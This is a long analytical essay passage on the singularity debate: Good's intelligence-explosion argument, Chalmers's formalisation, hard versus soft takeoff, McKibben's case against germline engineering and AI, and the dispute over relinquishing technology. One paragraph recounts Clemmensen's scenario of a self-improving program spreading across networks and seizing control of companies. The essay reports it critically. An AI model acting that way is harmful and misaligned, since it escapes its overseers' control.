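Vinge distinguished *weakly* superhuman minds, which are like human minds but run faster, from *strongly* superhuman ones, which differ in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely how they differ. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Much speculation considered only weak superhumanity, but he thought that people imagining the world after the singularity should think about the strong kind.

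Vinge had met the difficulty as a science-fiction writer. Writers who tried to work out what technology would do had once been able to put incomprehensible beings millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations led to such beings within decades, and Vinge wrote that these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge from other futurists and scientists, and several of them rejected his claim that people could not foresee what lay beyond the singularity. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and so could learn a good deal about a cleverer mind. He argued that the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead they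 looked, as it always had. Nick Bostrom remarked that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that physical laws, such as the likely impossibility of signalling faster than light, would limit even the cleverest machine.

These replies weaken the claim about prediction but not the case for an intelligence explosion. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) made the milder claim that what lies beyond a singularity is less knowable than what came before.

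### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He used *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

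1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if no obstacle, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He granted that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck and that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

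The second premise requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Computer programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible. Copying a brain may not be, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. This is a problem for the forecast Kurzweil made in 2001, because he preferred to get the software by scanning and copying the brain. If this had worked, it would have produced a machine of human ability, and going further would have required another method. Chalmers thought copied brains could help to find that method, for instance by working on the problem at high speed.

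The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is, say, 10 per cent more intelligent than its creators. If every machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least the same ratio, intelligence compounds and passes any level after enough steps. At 10 per cent a step, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps.

This works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the *proportionality thesis* and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption. The thesis would only have to hold for one family of machines through those 49 steps.

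Few of his critics took up the point. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his paper and said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

### How the futurists disagreed

The extropians and their allies read Good and Vinge closely, but they drew very different conclusions about how fast the change would be. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, presented the idea to general readers in *The Spike*, a book named after the shape that runaway progress would make on a graph. He was enthusiastic but had doubts. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) described extending a present curve into the future as "nothing but guesswork and faith". He rated the supposed climb of science towards a singularity five on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", where ten was the flat-earth theory.

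Broderick reported a bolder forecast by Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who expected a singularity before 1 May 2006. Clemmensen imagined a student who, at two in the morning, uses a decision-support program to improve the program itself. He uses the better version to improve the operating system, then spreads to the other computers in the dormitory and on campus. By six o'clock he is running on the whole web, and by the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies. Broderick called the date preposterous. Hanson thought the scenario was wishful thinking, because people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any visible takeoff.

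Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Hanson's collection that the final stage might take a fraction of a second and start from a program far less able than a person. He described the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts as a target, not a prediction.

Max More disagreed with Vinge on two points in the same collection. He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI. He observed that people already have human-level intelligence, yet the scientists who study the mind have not made themselves much cleverer. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world in days or weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. He thought the idea of a sudden break came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. In More and Kurzweil, More said he expected superintelligence to arise from networks or from close links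 between people and computers, with people taking part throughout.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge named the two sides of this disagreement. In a *soft takeoff*, the passage through the singularity takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec as holding this view. In a *hard takeoff*, the passage takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Vinge considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, but found it difficult to be optimistic about one. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race, and nobody would have time to plan.

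Vinge recommended intelligence amplification, which might let researchers keep up with events as they accelerated. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human beings carry millions of years of violent evolution in their brains, and that a machine designed from scratch could be less destructive. Vinge accepted this as a real danger. Hanson and Yudkowsky went on arguing about the speed of a takeoff, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

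### Diminishing returns

Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis. He supposed that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next machine, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with a steady gain of 10 per cent and with a slower decline, in which the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that. Human intelligence is set at 1.

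| Gain at each step | After 10 steps | After 49 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.55 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the gains halve each time, the machines never rise more than about 21 per cent above the human level. In the middle row, improvement has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ steps. Recursive improvement can therefore continue without end and without causing an intelligence explosion.

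Hanson gave reasons to expect diminishing returns. If designers make the easiest improvements first, each further improvement is harder, and the extra intelligence may only keep pace with the difficulty. Schooling teaches people how to learn, but additional years of study eventually become less valuable. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century without any acceleration. For decades, engineers had used better and better computers to design chips, which in effect made the engineers cleverer, yet Moore's law had not sped up because their design problems had become harder too.

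A defender can reply that none of these cases has the feedback loop in Good's argument, where the designer itself improves. The students and engineers had better tools and teaching, but nobody had redesigned their brains. Chalmers added that small differences in ability can have large effects, citing the difference between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who invents nothing of importance. His example shows that design ability can rise steeply over the human range, but not that the rise continues for another 49 steps, as the thesis requires.

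Chalmers also argued that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. How much speed alone can achieve is uncertain, as Vinge's example of the dog suggests. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, wrote that if programmers could model only a small insect, a computer a million times faster would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

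Vinge himself suggested how the returns might fail. In his 2005 talk he considered the possibility that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, and going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in hardware would only double the total gain. He expected the signs to include failures of large software projects and weak demand for faster hardware.

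Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concluded that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences do not overcome the case for scepticism. Hanson's examples put the burden of proof on those who expect steady returns. But they come from human designers, and in 2003 there was no machine on which to test the thesis directly.

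### Physical and economic bottlenecks

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, a clever machine may have to wait for slower processes. Chalmers described a *speed explosion*, an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the endless series would finish within four years. Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop the series before it reached infinity.

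Now suppose a factory also needs three months to make the chips for each new machine. That delay does not shrink, so 49 steps take about 16 years instead of four. If the delay is a year, they take about 53. After the first few steps, thinking takes almost no time, and intelligence grows by 10 per cent per delay period. A fixed delay of any length therefore turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, which may still be very fast.

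More's point about slow-changing organisations concerns such delays. He gave Kurzweil the example of companies that bought powerful customer-management software but did not benefit from it because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives. He added that programming tools seemed to improve slowly and that the slower parts of technology would hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that the time between a technology's invention and its widespread use was shrinking. He conceded that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, compared with every year for hardware, but pointed out that this was still exponential growth.

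The best answer to the bottleneck objection is that a machine could improve its own software on the computers it already has, without waiting for the factory. Yudkowsky expected the runaway to happen this way. Experiments in medicine or engineering would still take time, so even a sudden jump in machine intelligence could have gradual effects on human life. Max More took a similar view. He expected people and institutions to slow the early stages, but allowed that progress near the end might be faster than Kurzweil had calculated, once technology had freed the brain from its old limits.

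Chalmers thought a deliberate choice was more likely than any technical obstacle to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or the machines might decide not to build their successors. Vinge thought people could not keep refusing. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed, for the same reason, that the American government would not try to prevent AI.

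### What the argument means by intelligence

Good's reasoning treats intelligence as a single quantity, but many researchers deny that it is one. Even those who accept a general factor behind human test scores may doubt that it applies to machines. The proportionality thesis can also be true on one scale and false on another that ranks all machines in the same order. If a machine's score doubles at each step on one scale, it rises by one point at each step on a logarithmic version of that scale. The gain is 100 per cent every time on the first scale, but on the second it falls from 100 per cent (between 1 and 2) to 10 per cent (between 10 and 11). Chalmers responded by allowing only measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence.

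He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires an ability, which he called *G*, such that any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. Programming skill is a candidate. The argument also requires an ability *H* that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when *G* rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more *G* than they have, both abilities explode unless something intervenes.

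Clemmensen had similarly defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to design and build better computer hardware and software. This definition removes the vagueness but leaves open how much else would improve. Chalmers thought programming skill was more likely to lead to scientific skill than to happiness. He added that the programming machine wouldn't need these other abilities itself if it could build machines that had them. The restated argument for an explosion covers only abilities connected with programming, so it supports forecasts about science and engineering better than forecasts about life as a whole.

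### A spike without a date

In 2003 Jim Holt complained that McKibben and the futurists took a coming spike for granted. Good's argument answers part of this complaint by giving a mechanism that would make progress speed up sharply once machines could design better machines. It also explains why this didn't happen earlier, since no previous generation could build such machines. A critic has to show where the mechanism would fail, most naturally by challenging the proportionality thesis.

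The mechanism implies no starting date, and those who accepted it, or took it seriously, gave widely different ones. Good expected the machine by 2000 and Clemmensen by 2006. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 article he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades of writing. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the history of AI suggested that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

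Clemmensen gave a reason why nobody could date the event far ahead. If progress accelerates as he expected, most of the necessary advance happens in the final year, so people could tell little from the state of technology ten years earlier about how close the event is. He himself said it was illogical for anyone to agree with his forecast. A hard takeoff would be even harder to date. As Vinge described it, it would come without obvious warning, so a lack of signs would not be evidence either way. Holt could have accepted all of Good's argument and still asked why the explosion should come in his own lifetime.

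## McKibben's case: the change is coming and should be refused

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't imply a date. Bill McKibben needed at least a rough one, because *Enough* was a call for early action. He thought a society could give up a technology fairly easily before anyone had built it, but only with great difficulty afterwards. He took his forecast largely from the futurists and added his own moral argument.

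### Why McKibben needed the forecast

In Salon's 2003 interview *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough*, McKibben said he had always been interested in "threshold issues", where passing a certain point changes everything. He counted nuclear weapons as the first, climate change as the second and germline engineering as the next. He said that dealing with climate change would mean rewriting the basis of the economy, while germline engineering had the advantage that "we haven't done it yet". The Vermont newspaper Seven Days quoted a line from the book that makes the same comparison: "Unlike global warming, though, this genie is not out of the bottle."

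The time for refusing is short, because few people will campaign against a technology that seems centuries away, and once it exists, companies will profit from it and parents will want what other parents have. McKibben therefore had to convince readers that the technology was close but had not arrived. The futurists' "knee of the curve" suited this purpose. McKibben described it, in a phrase The Texas Observer quoted, as the place where "growth starts to go faster than human beings alone can manage".

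On germline engineering, McKibben also had evidence from biology. *Design-a-kid* (McKibben, 2003) describes a speech that Max More gave to his fellow extropians in August 1999. More addressed Mother Nature, thanked her briefly, and listed seven "amendments" that people would make to the human constitution. McKibben thought this was big talk but not impossible. He wrote that researchers had already done everything on the list to some extent in other animals, citing worms that lived seven times as long and mice that ran mazes twice as fast. In the book he argued that only "a thin tissue of ethical guidelines" kept scientists from trying such things on people.

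Several readers doubted this. Natalie Angier, in The New York Times Book Review, was "deeply skeptical" that anyone was close to producing designer babies. Stephen Talbott, who edited the newsletter NetFuture, disliked genetic engineering as much as McKibben did but thought McKibben believed too many of the engineers' promises. In *Me and My Double Helixes*, Talbott (2003) summarized McKibben's reasoning: studies of twins link nearly every trait to genes, and laboratory technique keeps improving, so engineers will eventually be able to install the traits they want. Talbott accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion. He argued that an organism responds as a whole to any change in its genes, so a precise insertion can have effects that nobody predicted. He compared the search for genes behind a trait with cancer research, which had linked the disease to a vast number of substances without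 explaining why one person gets it and another does not.

McKibben's moral argument could be right even if Talbott was right about the biology, but it would no longer be urgent. A reviewer for Salon (2003) found reading the book oddly like being handed a self-help manual while feeling fairly well. A cautious reader might still favour an early ban, since banning something that turns out to be impossible would do little harm. That argument is weaker than McKibben's and would not put germline engineering alongside climate change as a matter for immediate action.

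### Effort, choice and the engineered child

McKibben argued that earlier changes had each taken away some of the "context" that gave people's lives meaning. The car pulled people out of their local communities, television separated them from their neighbours, and widespread divorce made every family less secure. By 2003, he thought, people had little left to draw on except their own individuality, and germline engineering, which he called "one liberation too many", would take that too.

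McKibben's best-known example is the Ottawa marathon, which he ran at the age of 41 and described in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, a Guardian extract from the book (McKibben, 2003). He had trained for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes, which would qualify him for the Boston marathon. By about mile 23 his training could help him no further, and the race had become mainly a mental test. He finished in 3:19:46, with a clearer sense of his own strength and weakness. He then asked what the race would have meant if his parents had given him genes for extra red blood cells. He might have felt strong at mile 23, but he could not have known how much of that strength came from his training and character and how much from the added genes.

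He applied the same doubt to feelings. In an excerpt on his website, a sixteen-year-old girl feels happy for no obvious reason. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be making her body produce more serotonin, a chemical that affects mood. If her parents also raised her intelligence, she cannot even be sure that her questions are her own. In other passages, a minister gives his son genes for piety and a pianist gives her daughter genes for musical skill. McKibben thought that if the son could not question his faith, it would be "no faith at all".

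These examples support McKibben's claim that engineered people could never tell which feelings and achievements were theirs. He also claimed that they would have less freedom to choose than other people. He admitted that parents already try to shape their children, but said that children grow up largely by rebelling. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, a published exchange with Bailey, he wrote that "no one can rebel against the proteins their cells produce". A person who dislikes the effects of Prozac, an antidepressant, can stop taking it, but an engineered change of mood would last for life and the person's children would inherit it.

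McKibben accepted somatic gene therapy, which changes a living patient's cells without affecting the patient's descendants, and the screening of embryos for serious diseases. His childhood friend Kathy had died of cystic fibrosis, which engineers might one day remove from an embryo. He still opposed this use of engineering, because he expected people who had learned to repair lungs to move on to improving brains and tempers.

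His position on screening is hard to reconcile with this fear of a slippery slope. As F. Chessa pointed out in a review in the Journal of Medical Ethics (2004), McKibben admitted that no clear line separates screening for disease from screening for merely inferior traits, yet he thought societies could use screening safely. If they can do so without a clear line, he needed a further reason why they could not repair embryos without going on to enhance them. One possible reason is that screening only selects among the genes the parents already have, which limits how far it can go.

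### Do chosen genes constrain more than unchosen ones?

Ronald Bailey's main reply, in Reason's *Enough Already*, was that nobody chooses their own genes. A child whose parents chose nothing still gets a fixed set, which may include a grandmother's genes for early heart disease. To the extent that genes program people, they already program everyone. Bailey added that cheap genetic tests would soon show people how their genes affect their intelligence and temperament. If McKibben were right, this knowledge would also make them less free. Bailey thought it would make them freer, because they could use drugs or training to change what they disliked.

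In a review that Afflictor reprints in part, Jim Holt accused McKibben of "a vulgar variety of genetic determinism", the belief that genes determine how a person will live. McKibben had written that a child with engineered memory and height would have no more choice in life than a Hindu born untouchable. Holt asked why this was not also true of anyone with randomly assigned genes.

Talbott went further and called the argument self-defeating. A being that can be programmed is already an automaton, whoever programs it. McKibben wanted readers to choose freely to say "enough", while telling them that proteins decide what people choose. Chessa made a similar objection to the claim about self-knowledge. A gifted pianist today could worry that she owes her skill to her genes and deserves no praise, but such thoughts don't seem to do people much harm.

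These critics were right that engineered children would not be robots. A girl with genes for perfect pitch may never play an instrument. Bailey noted that even identical twins, who share all their genes and grew in the same womb, correlate at only about 60 to 70 per cent on traits such as intelligence, personality and weight.

They were less convincing in treating chance and parents as equivalent, because parents have purposes. McKibben described germline engineering as an extreme form of paternalism, and said Bailey was assuming that parents would choose only traits that gave their children more options. Gregory Stock, a UCLA researcher who championed the technology, expected devout parents to want children even more religious than themselves. Talbott distinguished conversation from manipulation. He wrote that attentive parents keep responding to what they discover in a child, even before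 birth, whereas genetic engineers impose a change without knowing what else it will do. Chessa thought McKibben had missed an opportunity to argue that parents who design a child are responsible for the child's genes in a way other parents are not, and that their guilt or expectations might weigh on the child.

Bailey's test for such choices was whether a reasonable person would consent to having the trait. He thought anybody would accept twenty extra IQ points, or protection from colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The test works well for abilities that are useful in almost any life, but badly for piety or ambition, because whether people are glad to have such a trait depends on values that the trait itself affects. A son engineered to be devout would probably approve of his parents' decision. Bailey also insisted that no government agency should ever control genetic engineering, so the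 parents who wanted a devout son would be the ones applying the test. McKibben's worry about parental power therefore supports some outside limit on what parents may choose, but not a refusal to remove the gene for a fatal disease.

Bailey had a good answer to McKibben's marathon example. Rock climbers use ropes and metal spikes without feeling that these spoil the climb, and a climber with engineered muscles would look for a harder cliff. McKibben later helped Bailey's case in his 2023 essay on AI, *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, by saying that people lose themselves in an activity when they are "at the limit of whatever our ability is". A runner with engineered blood would also reach a limit, at a faster pace. The runner would lose the right to take full credit for the finishing time, but runners born with unusual lungs have never had that right either.

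### The race between one child and the next

McKibben also objects that enhancements would keep improving. Suppose parents spend $5,000 on upgrades for their first child, and five years later the same money buys twice as much for their second. In a 2019 interview with Democracy Now!, McKibben compared the first child to an old iPhone. If upgrades kept doubling at that pace, a child born twenty years after the first would get sixteen times as many. Chessa found this part of *Enough* particularly vivid and asked how employers would treat older workers if the newer model were always better.

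Margaret Atwood thought the loneliness could be extreme. In The New York Review of Books, she pictured each generation on its own lily pad, a few hops behind the next and out of date before the age of twenty-one. These people would also lose their connection with the past and their ancestors, since their genes might come from anywhere. She thought McKibben had been too kind to human nature, because he had not considered parents who choose wrongly and face their teenagers' complaints, or an enemy who bribes the gene doctor.

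Unlike the marathon example, this argument depends on the pace of progress. If genetic enhancement improved for a decade and then levelled off, as on an S-curve, younger children would get about the same upgrades as their older siblings, and the race would end. More upgrades might also bring only small gains in ability; the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, for example, did not make grandparents obsolete.

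McKibben also feared that the gap between rich and poor would widen. Lee Silver, the Princeton geneticist, had predicted a division between the "GenRich", whose families could afford enhancement, and the "Naturals", whose families could not. Bailey replied that prices would fall quickly, so that most parents could soon buy the genes for health and intelligence that some children now get by luck. He also argued that political equality depends on people being responsible moral agents who can tell right from wrong, not on equal talent, and that this moral capacity does not vary with IQ.

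Falling prices would narrow the gap between rich and poor children of the same age. But the faster parents can get more enhancement for the same money, the sooner an older child falls behind a younger one. The falling prices that Bailey offers as an answer to inequality would therefore worsen the race between siblings, which his review did not discuss.

### Work without need and life without end

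McKibben thought nanotechnology would differ in kind from every earlier tool. In his article for The Ecologist, he supposed that it worked exactly as promised and that nobody lost control of it. Its supporters expected machines called universal assemblers that would turn dirt into steak. Farming and the Industrial Revolution had changed how people did the work of survival, but an assembler would abolish that work. McKibben called this both the best and the worst case, because he believed human meaning comes from human effort. His example was a neighbour who grew organic potatoes and spent all year working out when to plant and water them. The neighbour was not rich but seemed deeply happy.

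The marathon counts against McKibben's argument. Nobody needs to run 26 miles to survive, yet the race gave him the sense of purpose that he thought assemblers would destroy. He saw the difficulty and wrote that Western people sometimes had to "manufacture" meaning by running marathons, as if this were a poor substitute for the real thing, but his own description of the race suggests it was a good one. The neighbour's case is harder to answer, because someone who grows potatoes as a hobby while a machine makes them for free may find that the work no longer feels worth doing, even if every task is the same.

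McKibben also attacked the futurists' view of people as they are now. Robert Haynes, the president of an international genetics congress, had said that the power to manipulate genes should show people how far they are "biological machines". McKibben thought this view explained why such men could speak so casually of a posthuman future, since people who see no special meaning in human life have no reason to worry about losing it.

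Physical immortality filled McKibben with the "blackest foreboding". He thought that death gives moments their value: "Without mortality, no time." If life never ended, there would be no right time for anything. In *Keep Us Human*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that people find meaning in their limitations, and that an eternal robot might be nifty but would not be human. Atwood agreed and added that stories would end too, because a life without an ending gives a storyteller nothing to shape.

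Bailey answered that nobody would have to accept immortality all at once. Medicine would first offer somewhat longer lives, and people could see how they liked them. Anyone who found an endless life empty could still choose to die, so the problem was "self-correcting". McKibben also complained that immortality would divorce humanity from nature. Bailey thought an amicable separation might benefit both, since people who depend less on nature do it less harm.

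Bailey's position is stronger here than in the dispute about children, because an adult who takes a drug to live longer is choosing for himself and can stop, while an engineered child cannot undo the parents' choice. McKibben's own objection was that endless life would be empty for the person living it. He could also reply that long lives affect other people, since the young might wait centuries for land or power if the old never died, but that is a practical problem that a society might solve with rules.

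### Can a society refuse a technology?

Futurists often told McKibben that his wishes were irrelevant because people always push forward. He replied that self-restraint is what sets human beings apart. The beavers near his house build dams by instinct, and the sound of trickling water brings them out within minutes to repair a leak. People also build dams, but they can decide not to. He mentioned the campaigns that kept dams out of the Grand Canyon, and the Edwards Dam in Maine, which the American government breached in 1999 so that fish could pass.

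He offered three historical precedents for giving up a technology:

- *Ming China.* Between 1405 and 1430 the admiral Zheng He led at least seven voyages, with some 300 ships and nearly 30,000 men, as far as Arabia and Somalia. The emperors later burned the fleet and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts.
- *Tokugawa Japan.* In the seventeenth century the country's rulers outlawed firearms, and the ban lasted two centuries. The samurai thought guns were crude because any peasant could use one.
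- *The Amish.* This Christian community in North America examines each new technology and rejects those that would harm its way of life, including tractors and home telephones.

McKibben presented the end of the Chinese voyages as the decision of "a great people". Bailey thought this absurd, because the emperors wanted nothing to disturb their hold on their subjects and did not consult them. Japan's warriors had an obvious interest in disarming peasants, who at that time could not even have legal family names. Bailey wrote that autocrats in both countries held back technology for their own benefit.

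The Amish do decide for themselves, but Bailey argued that their example supports his own position. They live without tractors in a country that uses them, and their members can leave. McKibben and those who agreed with him could likewise refuse to engineer their own children without stopping others from doing so. McKibben wanted to settle questions of birth, disease and death through ordinary democratic politics, but Bailey held that these questions are personal and that voters should not decide them.

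Whether McKibben or Bailey is right about the Amish depends largely on how much enhancement helps children compete. An Amish farmer can keep using horses whatever his neighbours drive, at least while people still buy his produce. But parents who refuse enhancement when everyone else in town accepts it may leave their child in last place at school and at work. If enhancement gives a large advantage, leaving the choice to each family puts pressure on all of them, and McKibben has a reason to want a common rule. Bailey's solution works if the advantage is small or soon levels off.

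James McWilliams, the historian who reviewed the book for The Texas Observer, wrote that McKibben admitted the three precedents were a stretch. McWilliams agreed with McKibben that modern societies have one advantage over the Chinese, the Japanese and the Amish, in that the technologies do not exist yet. But he objected that all three cases lay outside capitalism, and that McKibben had avoided asking whether American companies would give up a profit to do what was right.

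The European Community's ban on germline engineering, which Holt mentioned in passing, was a more relevant precedent and was already in force. He saw it mainly as a sensible precaution against physical harm to the children. Elected governments had acted before anyone had an engineered child, so democracies can refuse a technology in advance when the danger is medical. The ban is little evidence of whether they would keep refusing once the procedure was safe, which is the case that worried McKibben.

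### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

Bill Joy had made relinquishment a public issue three years earlier with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He feared that the three technologies McKibben would later write about could make human beings an endangered species. He dated his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference.

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, expensive plants, so for half a century only governments could build them. Joy expected the new technologies to need little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Engineered organisms and tiny robots might also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. In a passage quoted on the website of IATP, an American farm-policy institute, he wrote that the atomic bomb and the arms race should have taught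 scientists a lesson. He called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, the "only realistic alternative".

Kurzweil accepted much of Joy's account of the dangers but rejected his remedy. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His two main reasons for continuing were that technology relieves suffering and that there was economic pressure to go on. He asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because somebody might misuse the science. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos in MIT Technology Review, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

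Kurzweil did support giving up some things. Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes his view that relinquishment "at the right level" should be part of the response. His example was the institute's proposed guideline, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build devices that can reproduce themselves in the natural environment but could continue all their other work.

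Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, his May 2000 reply to Joy. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He did not see how anyone could prevent every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that also promised wealth and cures. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and wrote that enforcing relinquishment would produce a dystopia.

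More's objection is stronger against Joy's proposal than against McKibben's. Joy feared a catastrophe that one laboratory could cause, so relinquishment would fail unless it was nearly universal. McKibben feared a world in which engineered children were normal, and a germline ban would still prevent that if a few rich families evaded it. Such a ban would also be easier to enforce, because germline engineering requires fertility clinics, which governments can license and inspect. It would become much harder to maintain if the few engineered children did so well that other parents demanded the same.

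McKibben's policy on genes was a form of fine-grained relinquishment, since he allowed somatic therapy and screening and rejected only inherited changes. His reason for drawing a line differed from Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil would give up technologies that were too dangerous to control, while McKibben would give up some even if they worked perfectly.

### From designer babies to chatbots

McKibben returned to the subject in *Falter: Has the Human Game Begun to Play Itself Out?* (2019), a book mainly about climate change. By "the human game" he meant everything that people do together, which has no goal except to continue and to be played well. By then, a scientist in China had announced the birth of twins with edited genes. In an interview with The Intercept, *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change What*, McKibben repeated his story of the inexplicably happy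 teenager and again called for resistance before a powerful industry had formed. His work on climate change had taught him how hard an established industry is to control. But he thought climate change should come first, because it could make everything else irrelevant.

AI mattered more in McKibben's thinking than it had in 2003. He told The Intercept that the fear of machines getting out of hand might or might not be justified, but that the loss of purpose worried him more. In another interview, Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he said that even AI that worked as intended would lead to "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning in the world". When the interviewer suggested he might be too alarmist, he answered that people had said the same about his climate warnings, and that he wished they had been right. Being right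 about climate change makes his judgement more credible, but the evidence for climate change came from measurements of the atmosphere, and he had nothing comparable for the loss of meaning.

The 2023 essay appeared shortly after several companies had released chatbots. In it, McKibben described *Enough* as a book about artificial intelligence and "companion technologies" such as robotics and genetic engineering, although in 2003 he had focused mainly on germline engineering. He asked what AI was for. Its supporters cited climate change and drug development, since AI programs could work out the structure of proteins far faster than laboratory experiments. He replied that human scientists could find the structures in a generation or two, and that engineers had already made solar and wind power cheap without AI. He thought people lacked the compassion to use them quickly. He also returned to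 the example of running, arguing that a person who only wanted to cover the distance of a marathon as fast as possible could drive a car.

The essay makes an argument about risk that McKibben did not need in *Enough*. He noted that some people building AI believed it might cause human extinction. He conceded that some patients who needed a drug sooner would die if research slowed, but thought it mathematically sound to err on the side of avoiding extinction. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so a delay that caused fewer deaths than that would be worth it. But he did not estimate how much a delay would lower the risk, and if the reduction would be very small, Kurzweil's question about the cancer patients remains a strong objection.

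An open letter published that day asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. McKibben thought that slowing the work by any peaceful means was sane. He also cited new precedents, saying that societies had so far reined in nuclear weapons, biological weapons and designer babies. These fit modern politics better than the Ming fleet does, but governments built the weapons before agreeing to limit them. Only designer babies come close to a technology that societies refused in advance. By 2023 it was too late to refuse AI in advance, because the companies and their customers already existed. McKibben was asking for the kind of halt he had described twenty years earlier as much harder to achieve.

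In 2026, AI developers themselves asked for a slower pace. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", made the request, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeated it in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed control.

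Amodei's three steps concern how fast companies build more powerful AI and who checks it, on the assumption that companies will keep building it. McKibben had asked why anyone should build it at all. An evaluator can test whether a system is dangerous or disobedient, but McKibben objected in 2019 to AI that does exactly what its makers intended.

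## The sceptics' case: the forecasts assume a spike in progress

McKibben wanted people to refuse the coming change and the futurists wanted to speed it up, but both arguments depended on the change being close. Sceptics replied that neither side had shown that it was. In their view, the evidence showed only that technology was advancing, and perhaps accelerating. They argued that the sudden rise in the forecasts came from how the forecasters drew a curve, extended it or chose which events to plot.

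Jim Holt called this assumption McKibben's "deeper fallacy", more serious than his genetic determinism. In the passage that Afflictor reprints, Holt describes the futurists' hopes. They would have their brains frozen at death, then thawed a couple of decades later and repaired by tiny robots. After that they would add silicon chips, upload their minds to a computer and keep several copies as insurance. All of this might be possible but still centuries away.

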